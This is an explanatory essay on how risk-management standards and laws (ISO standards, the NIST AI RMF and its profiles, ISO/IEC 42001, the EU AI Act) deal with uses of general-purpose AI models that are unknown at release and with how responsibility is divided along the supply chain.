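# How AI risk frameworks deal with uses that are unknown when a model is released

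## Why risk management starts from a known use

AI risk management means finding out how an AI product could hurt people, judging how likely and serious the harm would be, and acting on the result. Its methods come largely from older fields such as machinery and medical devices, where a manufacturer can state what a product is for before selling it. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products; the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. The developer releases such a model before anyone knows most of its uses, so these methods fit it badly.

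Several organisations usually stand between such a model and the people it affects. The upstream developer, which EU law calls the provider of the model, trains and releases it. People use the model through an AI system, the working product built around it, with its interface, tools, instructions and filters. A downstream provider builds someone else's model into its own AI system. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. For example, a hospital might deploy a symptom checker that a software firm built on an upstream developer's model, and the developer might never hear of the hospital. The developer would then not know the context of use: who uses the system, for what task, in what setting, with what tools and under what supervision.

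### The cycle and its origins

In the standard cycle, an organisation states the use, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, treats the risks that are too high, and monitors what happens afterwards. It then uses what it learns from monitoring to revisit the earlier steps.

Much of this approach comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint guide for people who draft safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), is known as Guide 51. The first steps in its procedure are to identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and then the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The next steps are to identify the hazards, estimate the risk, and reduce it to a tolerable level.

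Medical-device makers follow the same order under the ISO 14971 standard, which grew out of a 1998 document that covered only risk analysis. The first full edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2000), listed intended use as Step 1, hazards as Step 2, risk estimation as Step 3 and post-production information as Step 13, the last step. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), still puts intended use before hazards and risk estimation.

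ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is broader. It offers guidance on any kind of risk to any kind of organisation, and organisations cannot be certified against it. Its opening step, "scope, context and criteria", concerns the organisation and its surroundings more than the use of one product, but it serves a similar purpose. The New South Wales Government's guide for public agencies, *Risk Management Process*, explains that scope and context inform which types of risk an agency considers, how it measures them and which ones it can accept.

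ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 consider only harm, and define risk as the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The second definition is the useful one for AI safety, and several other terms come with it.

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. AI frameworks need a broader definition, since a rejected job applicant may suffer discrimination without any injury. A hazard is a possible source of harm. For example, electricity is a hazard in a medical device, and a confident wrong answer about a drug dose is a hazard in a chatbot. A hazard can do damage only when people, property or the environment are exposed to it, which the standards call a hazardous situation.

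Intended use is the use that the supplier's information describes. Under ISO 14971 it typically covers the patients, the users and the place of use as well as the task. EU law uses a similar term, "intended purpose", for the use that a provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Where a supplier gives no information, the ISO/IEC definition relies on "generally understood patterns of usage", which works for a familiar product such as a hammer but gives little help with a new kind of product, because no pattern exists yet.

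Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or, under EU law, from interaction with other systems. *Medical Devices* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO's official guidance on applying ISO 14971, gives the example of a single-use device. Usability tests showed that people understood the warning against reuse but that some would probably reuse the device anyway. The manufacturer therefore has to analyse the risk of reuse and may need a safeguard stronger than a warning. Such misuse need not be malicious, and forbidding it does not free a supplier from having to address it.

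### What depends on the first step

Identifying hazards is the step that depends most directly on the first. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, a manufacturer can deduce hazards from two facts about use, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, and from the characteristics of the device that affect safety.

The likelihood of harm also depends on how the device is used. According to the guidance, estimating it requires knowing how often people use the device, who they are, how many there are, and how long and under what circumstances they are exposed. The guidance then splits the probability of harm into two parts, the chance that a hazardous situation arises (P1) and the chance that it leads to harm (P2).

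One of its examples is an electrical device with an insulated wire beneath a cover. The insulation cracks with a probability of 0.01 and falls off with a probability of 0.10. The user switches the device on (0.10) and then removes the cover (0.10). Multiplying these four probabilities gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. The chance that the exposed user then touches the wire and dies is 1 in 1,000, so the chance of death is 1 in 100 million. The probability that the cover is removed depends on who uses the device. In a workshop where technicians always removed it, P1 would be ten times higher for the same device.

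Severity also varies with circumstances. The same electric shock can cause a muscle contraction or a cardiac arrest, depending partly on how long it lasts and where on the body it lands. The choice of how to treat a risk depends on all of these circumstances. ISO/IEC rank safer design first, guards second and information for users last. They also point out that an employer can train workers and require protective equipment, which often has no equivalent at home. Someone can only write a warning such as "Do not use with neonates" after thinking about which patients the device will be used on.

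Even monitoring depends on the first step, writing down the intended use, because drift from that use can't be detected without a record of it. Under the medical guidance, manufacturers ask whether the intended use is still valid, whether unforeseen misuse has occurred, and whether use for other applications is rising.

Another reason product law starts from a known use is that the use determines what counts as good enough, and therefore what to test. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes how EU rules set different requirements for the same object depending on its purpose. A manufacturer of geotextile, a permeable fabric for reinforcing or draining ground, must meet one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. This also limits the manufacturer's burden, since the maker of road fabric does not have to prove that it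 would hold in a dam.

The cycle has never required complete knowledge at the start. Under the medical guidance, manufacturers are expected to get better at anticipating misuse over the life of a device, which is why the whole process is iterative. Hazards can also come from the product itself, such as the sharpness of a scalpel, and not only from how it is used. Boine and Rolnick make this point about AI, calling it a misconception that a system's capacity for harm depends exclusively on whether someone deploys it in a high-stakes context. A developer can indeed learn something about hazards by studying what a model is able to do. But to estimate risk, the developer also needs to know how often people will use those abilities and who will be affected, and can't learn either from the abilities alone.

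### Expected harm across contexts

A formula makes the dependence easier to see. For each context of use c, let n be the number of uses, p the chance that one use leads to harm, and s the severity of that harm. Then:

Expected harm = the sum, over all contexts c, of n(c) × p(c) × s(c)

In this invented example, a model handles 1,000,000 sessions. In nearly all of them people draft text, but in a few they use the model for medical triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A minor nuisance has a severity of 1, and a triage error has a severity of 100.

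| Context (invented example) | Sessions | Chance of harm per session | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Medical triage | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | about 1,001 |

Triage makes up a thousandth of the sessions and almost all of the expected harm. Suppose that in the second month triage grows to 10,000 sessions while drafting stays the same. Total expected harm rises to about 10,001 even though the model hasn't changed, so an assessment that was accurate in the first month would now be too low by a factor of ten.

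Sampling would not reliably reveal the problem either. A developer who drew 500 of the original sessions at random would have about a 61 per cent chance of finding no triage sessions.

The formula simplifies the standards, which define risk as a combination of probability and severity but don't require multiplying the two. The medical guidance recommends analysing them separately, for instance by placing each risk on a grid. A single sum can also treat a hundred nuisances as equal to one serious injury, which many people would reject. The formula is useful for showing which facts an assessor needs, but less so for deciding what a society should tolerate.

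With a narrow product, the assessor has most of those facts. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit, compared narrow tools with foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) in comments to NIST, the US government's standards institute. A tool built only to scan résumés, CDT (2024) wrote, may carry a high risk of employment discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm. For a foundation model considered in the abstract, both risks may be unknown, because the assessor usually cannot see how downstream users will deploy it or how application developers will fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular purpose. The assessor therefore lacks the facts to apply the formula to some uses and does not know about others at all.

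CDT argued that such models should go through the same risk management process as other AI, supported by better catalogues of possible harms and more research into what users and downstream deployers actually do. It also accepted that nobody can define every risk in advance. A catalogue can remind an assessor to add a row for self-harm, but the assessor needs another source for the number of sessions in that row.

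### Three kinds of ignorance

"Unknown use" can mean several things, and some of them break more of the cycle than others.

The mildest case is a known use of unknown frequency. In the invented example, the developer expects triage, has tested for it, and knows that one session in a hundred leads to harm of severity 100, but doesn't know how many sessions there will be. The number could be 1,000 or 10,000, so although the developer has identified the hazard, its estimate of the total harm could be off by a factor of ten. It can still see that one triage session carries a million times the expected harm of one drafting session, and can decide that triage needs safeguards at any volume.

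The medical standards also let a manufacturer use a broad range or a worst-case limit when a probability is unknown. If it knows only one of P1 and P2, it can set the other to 1, which is enough for a decision if the result is clearly negligible or clearly too high. If it cannot estimate the probability of harm at all, under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance it judges the risk by severity alone. That rule is workable for a device with a handful of possible harms, but for a general-purpose model it would rank every conceivable route to a death equally, however remote, and so give a developer little help in choosing between them.

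An unknown setting disrupts risk management more, even when the use is known. Suppose the developer knows that people will run exactly 1,000 triage sessions, but not whether a nurse will check each answer or a patient will act on it alone at home. If a nurse catches nine errors in ten, the chance of harm per session falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the total in the example drops from about 1,001 to about 101. If the patient is alone and far from a hospital, a mistake may be more severe. Estimation fails again because both the chance and the severity of harm per session are uncertain. Risk treatment fails too, since an instruction to confirm the answer with a clinician is a real safeguard in a clinic but may do very little for a patient alone at home at night.

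Often someone further down the supply chain does know the setting. Under ISO 14971, anyone who changes a device's intended use without acting for the original manufacturer, and supplies it under their own name, should count as the manufacturer of the modified device. The duty to run the risk management cycle then moves to the party that can complete its first step. Applied to AI, the rule would suit a software firm that turns a general model into a symptom checker. It would not cover a person who types their symptoms into a general chatbot, because that person has changed the use without supplying anything to anyone.

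The remaining case is a use or ability that nobody has listed. Hazard identification misses it, so no later step can address it. The formula has no row for it, so the total is the same as if someone had checked the risk and found it to be zero. Judging by severity alone does not help, because nobody can rate a harm that has not been named.

Guide 51 offers a partial defence. It directs drafters of standards to consider uses that can be predicted from existing users' experience, even if the supplier never intended them. A new model has no users yet, but users of earlier and similar models can stand in for them, much as the medical guidance lets manufacturers learn from comparable devices. Their experience is least useful when a model can do something earlier models could not. Boine and Rolnick's definition of general-purpose AI allows for this by including tasks the system wasn't specifically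 trained to do.

Managing the risks of unlisted uses therefore depends mostly on monitoring, the last step of the cycle. When monitoring reveals a hazard that nobody had recognised, the manufacturer adds it and repeats the analysis. This can work well if the people monitoring can see the use and the first harms discovered are small enough to learn from.

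## Judging risk in each use: NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

One response to unknown uses is to leave most of the risk assessment, and the decision whether to go ahead, to the organisation nearest the use. In the invented triage example, a nurse's checks cut the chance of harm tenfold, although the model stayed the same. The hospital knows whether it employs that nurse, which patients it treats, what languages they speak and what staff do when the software fails. An upstream developer can't learn any of this by testing its model, because these aren't facts about the model.

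Supporters of this approach also argue that a process lasts longer than a list of hazards, which goes out of date as models gain new abilities. An instruction to find out who is affected and how they could be harmed still works for a product that nobody had imagined when the instruction was written. The history of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* gives this argument some support. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and suggested large language models as a possible subject for a later supplement. Eighteen months later, it published a supplement on generative AI that fitted into the framework's existing steps.

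Judging each use also focuses effort on the riskiest uses. One customer may use a model to draft advertisements while another uses the same model to help decide who gets a loan, and the second use deserves far more scrutiny. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has written a framework for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in areas from credit decisions to customer service. Its first listed component is "defined purpose and permitted use", and its second is a classification of the risk (OCC, 2026). A bank can complete both for its own loan software, even if the developer of the underlying model could not.

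NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 both build on this view, but they are also meant for organisations that develop AI, including upstream developers, who are furthest from the use.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's framework is voluntary and covers every sector. It defines the risk of harm much as Guide 51 does. The framework divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and then into numbered subcategories that describe results to achieve. The subcategories are not a checklist or a fixed sequence. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern, continue with Map, and return to each function as circumstances change.

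Govern concerns the organisation itself. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff document who does what, and the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems. It also needs policies for risks from other firms' software and data, and a fallback in case a high-risk third-party system fails. A hospital might name a clinician who can switch off the symptom checker, and plan how reception staff will handle patients while it is off. An upstream developer can do most of this too, since little of it depends on a particular use.

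Map covers the first steps of the standard cycle. Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents the system's intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses, applicable laws and norms, and the "prospective settings in which the AI system will be deployed". It also records the types of users, what they expect, and its own assumptions about how they will use the system. Other subcategories cover the limits of the system's knowledge, how people will oversee its output, and the intended scope of application. Under Map 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts and public incident reports. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed.

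The Measure and Manage functions build on the results of Map, and NIST warns that risk management is "difficult to perform" without knowledge of the context. It also acknowledges that developers often don't know how people will use their systems, which means they often lack the knowledge that Measure and Manage depend on.

NIST's online Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, deals with this more directly. In its guidance on Map, NIST tells organisations to expect that people will reuse, repurpose and possibly misuse widely deployed AI tools, whatever the developer intended. It suggests reviewing "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. It also suggests considering a "no-go" decision when mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult. NIST offers this only as an option and doesn't say how much unmapped use is too much,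 so a developer can follow the Playbook and still release a general-purpose model, even though the advice, taken literally, could count against releasing any such model.

Under Measure, an organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and records any it can't measure. Measure 2.3 calls for evidence of performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, because laboratory results "may differ from risks that emerge in operational, real-world settings". NIST later began to study this gap in a field-testing programme called ARIA. The hospital can test its symptom checker on the symptoms its own patients report and have its nurses review the answers. The upstream developer can also test its model on medical questions, but first has to guess which conditions will resemble real use.

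A developer can still carry out part of NIST's Measure function without guessing which products will use the model. NIST's account of robustness includes limiting harm when a system operates in an unexpected setting. A developer could, for example, test whether a model urges a user to seek emergency care when they mention crushing chest pain in the middle of a conversation about recipes. Such tests help with hazards that a developer can imagine turning up anywhere, but they don't estimate how often those hazards will occur.

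Under Manage, an organisation uses the results to decide whether to proceed, rank the risks, and choose whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. Several subcategories suit unknown uses well. They cover preparing to respond to previously unknown risks, keeping the ability to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and monitoring systems after deployment. Organisations also document the remaining risks for users and for "downstream acquirers", the organisations that obtain the system from them. An upstream developer can describe a known weakness to its customers without knowing exactly what each of them will build.

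NIST sets one general limit, which is that if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks. Below that level, each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear. Two developers could therefore follow all four functions, measure the same error rate in medical answers, and reach opposite decisions about release.

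There is little evidence that the framework reduces harm. When NIST published it, NIST left evaluating its effectiveness for later. NIST also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives. The main support for it is therefore the argument about who has the knowledge to judge risk in each use, which is good for the hospital but weaker for the upstream developer.

### The Generative AI Profile and later revisions

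NIST adapts the framework to particular circumstances through documents called profiles. A profile can cover one application, such as hiring, or a technology that many sectors use. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* website, NIST released the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. This profile covers systems that generate content such as text, images and computer code.

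The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (confident false statements), easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful bias, and problems with components from other suppliers. The original framework had no such list. NIST needed one within eighteen months, which weakens the claim that a flexible process can do without it, since even a hospital that knows its patients very well may never think to check for confabulation.

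The profile also distinguishes risks at the level of the model or system, of a particular application, and of the wider ecosystem, which helps to divide the work of assessing them. An upstream developer can investigate before release whether its model gives useful instructions for making a weapon. But it can only estimate whether a confabulated answer will lead a patient to delay treatment, because that depends on the application, and the developer has to make assumptions about the patient and the setting.

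In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest actions for each subcategory they cover and single out those they consider most valuable for upstream developers. These include preparing a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system whose risk is unacceptable, publishing an acceptable use policy, and planning how to measure risks from foreseeable misuse and off-label use. They also suggest recording, in the inventory of AI systems, which underlying model and version each system uses. If someone finds a flaw in a version, a software firm with such an inventory can quickly find every product that uses that version.

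These actions make hazards less likely to go unnoticed, but an upstream developer can't learn from them who will use its model or under what supervision. A separate NIST draft on misuse, AI 800-1, focuses more on what a model can do.

NIST was still revising the original framework in August 2026, according to its resource centre. NIST also reports there that the White House's AI Action Plan directed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes affect which harms the framework names, and would not help a developer find out how people will use its model.

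Most of NIST's newer work is about security or particular sectors. In April 2026 it released a concept note, an early outline, for a profile on critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors. The planned profile continues NIST's approach of judging risk in each use, since a water company can describe its own treatment plant.

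NIST has also drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile belongs to NIST's separate cybersecurity framework, but KPMG reports that NIST intends organisations to use the profile and both frameworks together. A NIST manager quoted in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) expected the profile that summer, along with sets of security controls for predictive, generative and agentic AI. Agentic systems carry out tasks with some independence, for instance by using other software. The controls could help an organisation secure such a system, but it could still give a patient bad advice.

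### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. The standard applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets its requirements.

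Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation first identifies the laws, market conditions and internal circumstances that affect its work, the people and bodies with an interest in it, and its own role, such as developer or user of AI. It then decides which of its activities the management system will cover. As with ISO 31000, an upstream developer can start the process without knowing how people will use its product, because "context" here means the organisation's own circumstances.

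The organisation then assesses risk. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and consequences, and decides which risks to treat first. ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document from 2023, explains how to do this by adapting the general process of ISO 31000 to AI. Organisations can't be certified against it, but they can use it to design the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

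ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment, which covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The organisation has to consider deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, as well as the system's technical and social setting. It must then use the results in its risk assessment. An upstream developer again lacks information it needs, because it can't tell from its own context whether, for example, a patient is alone at home.

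To treat its risks, the organisation selects controls and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A of the standard. It must justify leaving out any of the 38. Under control A.9.4, the organisation should make sure that it uses an AI system in line with the system's intended uses and documentation. This works well for the hospital if the documentation reads "for adults, with a nurse reviewing every answer", but restricts very little if it describes a general assistant for any lawful task.

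The controls in A.10 cover an organisation's relationships with others. A.10.2 has it allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. A.10.3 deals with suppliers and A.10.4 with customers. In a table comparing the two documents, NIST matches its subcategories on third-party risk to the ISO/IEC guidance on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers. A software firm could therefore use much of the same paperwork for both, such as a contract recording that the upstream developer tests the model and the firm tests the symptom checker.

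A certificate shows that auditors found the management system to conform to the standard, within its stated scope, but not that any particular model is safe. For example, an upstream developer might find a harmful error in 1 in 100 triage sessions, judge this acceptable under its own criteria and document the decision properly. An auditor could find that the process conforms, while a hospital could reasonably refuse to use the model. Certification also normally runs in three-year cycles with yearly checks, and a developer may release several models between two checks.

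The certificate still has some value for a customer as evidence that someone outside the company has looked for assigned responsibilities, risk records and a way of correcting failures. A software firm that buys access to a model can reasonably expect a certified developer to have an assessment on file and can ask to see it, but the firm would still need to test its own symptom checker.

### Filling in an impact assessment before release

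ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an AI system impact assessment. The suggested contents of the assessment include the system and its intended uses, the data and model, the deployment environment, the affected parties, and the reasonably expected benefits and harms, including those from misuse. The table uses invented entries to apply some of these to the hospital in the running example and to the developer of the model that its symptom checker uses.

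| Part of the assessment | What the hospital can record | What the upstream developer can record before release |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model | What its suppliers disclose | How it trained and tested the model |
| Intended uses | Checking adults' symptoms before a nurse calls | Uses it plans to support, such as drafting text and answering questions |
| Deployment environment | Its own clinics, languages, software and staffing | Assumed countries, languages, tools and supervision |
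| Affected parties | Its patients, their relatives and its staff | Assumed groups of users and other people |
| Foreseeable misuse | Staff skipping the nurse's review at busy times | Misuse seen in tests or with earlier models, at an assumed frequency |

The developer knows more than the hospital about the data and the model, so leaving the whole assessment to the hospital would lose useful information. The last three rows are harder for the developer. It can learn about languages from its existing customers and about misuse from its earlier models, but it has to assume that the next model's users will behave similarly.

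Affected parties are especially hard to list because many of them never use the system. A developer can study its account holders, but it has no comparable record of the job applicants whose CVs an employer pastes into a chatbot, or of the child whose parent asks about a fever. The employer and the parent know who the answer is about, but neither is likely to fill in an impact assessment.

The misuse row has a different problem, because people can only misuse a product that has an intended use. If a developer describes its model as suitable for any lawful task, a patient who relies only on it for triage is arguably using it as intended. A developer that searched only for crimes and breaches of its usage policy would miss this use. Describing the intended uses more narrowly would help, but the developer would then have to decide what to do about everyone who goes beyond them.

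Assumptions can still be useful if the developer writes them down and tests how much the risk estimate depends on them. Suppose the developer assumes that a nurse reviews every triage answer, which gives the earlier figure of 1 harmful session in 1,000. If half the sessions have no nurse, and those sessions cause harm at a rate of 1 in 100, the average rises to 5.5 in 1,000. The developer can't know the true share before release, but it can report both figures and state that the lower one depends on nurse review. The hospital could then check whether nurses review every answer, if the software firm passes the information on.

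A developer could also complete the assessment by recording only the lower figure, but the document would be less useful, even though it would look more reassuring. Readers therefore need to check which entries come from observation and which are guesses.

### Berkeley's version for upstream developers

The profile by Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps NIST's functions and numbering but rewrites many of the steps for developers of general-purpose models. Version 1.1 appeared in January 2025. The profile is intended to give guidance that "does not rely on great certainty about each specific end-use application". It also recommends that developers consider, before release, what downstream systems are likely to add to a model, such as access to other software tools.

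The most direct change is to Map 1.1, in which NIST asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to identify the reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of a model, even when it has no specific intended purpose. The suggested categories of misuse include producing disinformation and helping people to make weapons. The developer then considers impacts on individuals, groups and society. The profile supplies questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how biased data could affect the right to equal treatment.

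This gives a developer a starting point when the line for intended purpose would be blank or contain only "general assistance". Under Map 2.1, Barrett and colleagues also recommend describing each type of foreseeable use separately. They point out that a classification framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classified the language model GPT-3 for only one specific use, although such a model can have many uses with different risks. In the triage example, drafting and triage would each get their own row.

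The second control is the schedule in Govern 1.5. A developer looks for possible uses from the planning and design stages onwards, and for possible misuse at every major stage of the model's life. It revisits both at key milestones or at least once a year, whichever comes first. For the largest models, it also does this after training, when staff have had a chance to discover what the model can do. After release, it adds what it learns from downstream developers and from monitoring misuse of its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model.

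The way people use a popular model can change a lot in a year. In the earlier example, use for triage grew tenfold in a month. The annual review is only a minimum, however, and a developer that monitors its API could notice such growth much sooner. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers would have less information about how it is used.

The third control, in Map 1.5, deals with abilities that nobody has yet listed. A developer sets thresholds for unacceptable risk and then considers leaving a "margin of safety" between those thresholds and the worst plausible failure. Engineers similarly give a lift rated for ten people a cable that can hold far more weight. The developer would stop or add safeguards while the worst failure that testers can plausibly foresee is still some way below the threshold, because the testers may have missed something.

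An engineer can measure a load in kilograms and test cables until they break, but no common unit exists for abilities that testers have failed to find. Barrett and colleagues allow thresholds based on numbers, descriptions or both, but they don't specify how large the margin should be. A cautious developer can still use the idea to justify acting early, though a less cautious one can claim to have a margin without showing that it is wide enough.

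Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practices for these developers are still at an early stage, and that their profile doesn't give all the guidance a particular industry may need. The software firm in the triage example would still need medical guidance. But the profile gives the upstream developer a way to do part of the work before that firm becomes a customer.

### When each organisation relies on another

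A common objection to process rules is that each organisation can assume another has done the assessment. The upstream developer tells its customers to test the model for their own uses. The software firm assumes that a large AI company must have tested the medical answers. The hospital sees the software firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and assumes that someone has tested the symptom checker. All three could have their records in order without anyone having tested the checker on the hospital's patients.

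NIST describes responsibility for trustworthy AI as shared by everyone involved, and does not assign each task to a particular party. It also notes that organisations deploying a pre-trained model may not recognise that their use carries risks the original developer did not see.

More than three years later, in November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants from government, industry and elsewhere. ("SI" stands for super intelligence. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that a White House order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use this term instead of AI.) The workshop's areas for future work included clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users, which suggests that organisations still lacked a clear division of work. The workshop was about responding to incidents,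 so it doesn't prove that they were skipping assessments before release.

Defenders of the process approach reply that the tasks should be allocated, which ISO/IEC 42001 already covers in control A.10.2. Barrett and colleagues offer a rule for this in their version of Govern 2.1. An organisation is responsible for a task if it has the information or capability to act constructively or the opportunity to develop that capability, or if its access to these is substantially greater than that of others in the supply chain. The rule also applies if the organisation "reasonably" believes that it might have such access, so a developer can't avoid a task by choosing not to check what access it has.

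The upstream developer is clearly responsible for some tasks, such as running tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, identifying foreseeable misuse, and giving other firms the information they need. The software firm establishes the specific context of use, asks for missing information, and reports serious flaws to the developer. If the firm fine-tunes the model, it should also consider running some of the upstream tests, because fine-tuning can create abilities the original model lacked.

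The rule also covers a person who types their symptoms into a general chatbot, a case that the medical-device standard left out. No other firm stands between that person and the developer running the chatbot. The developer can also observe how people use it, so it has more information than anyone else and should do the assessment. If the person runs a downloaded model at home, the developer may never learn of the conversation, and the rule helps much less.

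This reply to the objection is convincing in theory. Because the conditions overlap, two organisations are more likely to both assess a risk than to both ignore it, and duplicated work is usually less harmful than a missed risk. But the Berkeley profile is voluntary, and each organisation judges for itself what it could reasonably have known. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that one company has recorded its share of the work, but the audit doesn't establish that the company's suppliers and customers have done theirs.

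Even if tasks are divided perfectly by use, organizations can miss harm that is rare in each place. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each run 1,000 triage sessions with products built on the same model, and that a flaw in the model causes a serious injury in 1 session in 100,000. The expected number of injuries is ten across all the clinics but only 0.01 at each one, and about 99 per cent of clinics will see none. A clinic could assess its own use carefully and correctly conclude that an injury there is unlikely.

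Barrett and colleagues address this by asking upstream developers to look for failures that could occur across many applications at once, and downstream firms to report serious incidents to those developers. The upstream developer is often best placed to combine the reports because the applications all use its model. If the few affected clinics report only to their own software suppliers, each supplier may see a single isolated accident, and the developer may not learn of any of them.

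## Answering for every use not excluded: the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is firmer about who must assess risks. It makes one organisation, the provider, legally responsible for assessing the risks of each high-risk AI system before the system goes on sale. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for, and this test is hard to apply when a company sells an assistant for every kind of task.

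One argument for holding that company responsible is fairness. Suppose two firms sell software built on the same model to the same recruiter, and both products can rank CVs. One firm calls its product a CV ranker, and the other calls its product an assistant for any office task. If duties applied only to the uses a firm names, only the first firm would have to test for unfair rankings, and firms would have a reason to describe their products vaguely.

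The second firm also earns money from recruiters and can test its assistant more thoroughly than they can. It doesn't have to predict every use, because it can tell customers that the product isn't for hiring and stop advertising it to recruiters. On this view, a company shouldn't profit from a use that it has neither assessed nor excluded.

### How the intended purpose decides the class

The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) of the Act also covers "the specific context and conditions of use". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider's own materials determine that purpose, so an advertisement can count as much as a manual.

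Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk by two routes. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The symptom checker in the earlier example could qualify if it counted as a medical device that needs such an assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education, employment and access to credit. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

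Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk class, for instance those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the provider has to assess the intended use before selling the system, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Human oversight doesn't lower a system's risk class. In the triage example, a nurse's checks would help manage the risk, but the symptom checker would stay in the same class.

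These rules work well for a product with a clear use. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose is harder to identify for general-purpose systems and agents, and that a new use can move a system into a higher risk class.

### What Article 9 requires on misuse

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a version of the standard risk management cycle throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then evaluates the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with any others it discovers through post-market monitoring, the gathering of evidence about the system after release. Finally, it takes measures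 to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Under *Recital 65* of the Act's preamble, in the same European Commission edition, the provider should look for misuse that stems from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, the provider of a CV ranker might intend recruiters to read every application, but it should expect that a busy recruiter will sometimes reject everyone below tenth place unread. The provider should describe this danger in its instructions and might also change the design, perhaps by grouping applicants instead of numbering them. It doesn't have to retrain the system to deal with misuse, but the recital encourages it to consider doing so.

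Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose. The provider of a CV ranker, for example, could prepare 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and decide beforehand in how many pairs the system may rank the two CVs differently. Nobody can say which thresholds would suit a general-purpose product whose intended purpose is "any task at work".

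The duty to consider misuse under Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. If a general assistant is outside that class, its provider has no Article 9 duty to consider that managers might use it to rank job applicants, however predictable that use is. Whether the duty applies therefore depends heavily on how broadly regulators read a system's intended purpose.

### When a customer becomes the provider

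A system can also become high-risk after its sale. Under *Article 25* (European Commission online edition), another organisation takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same applies if it changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. This resembles the medical-device rule described earlier but applies more widely, because a deployer can become the provider even if it supplies the system to nobody else.

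The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also introduced fines for failing to provide this help.

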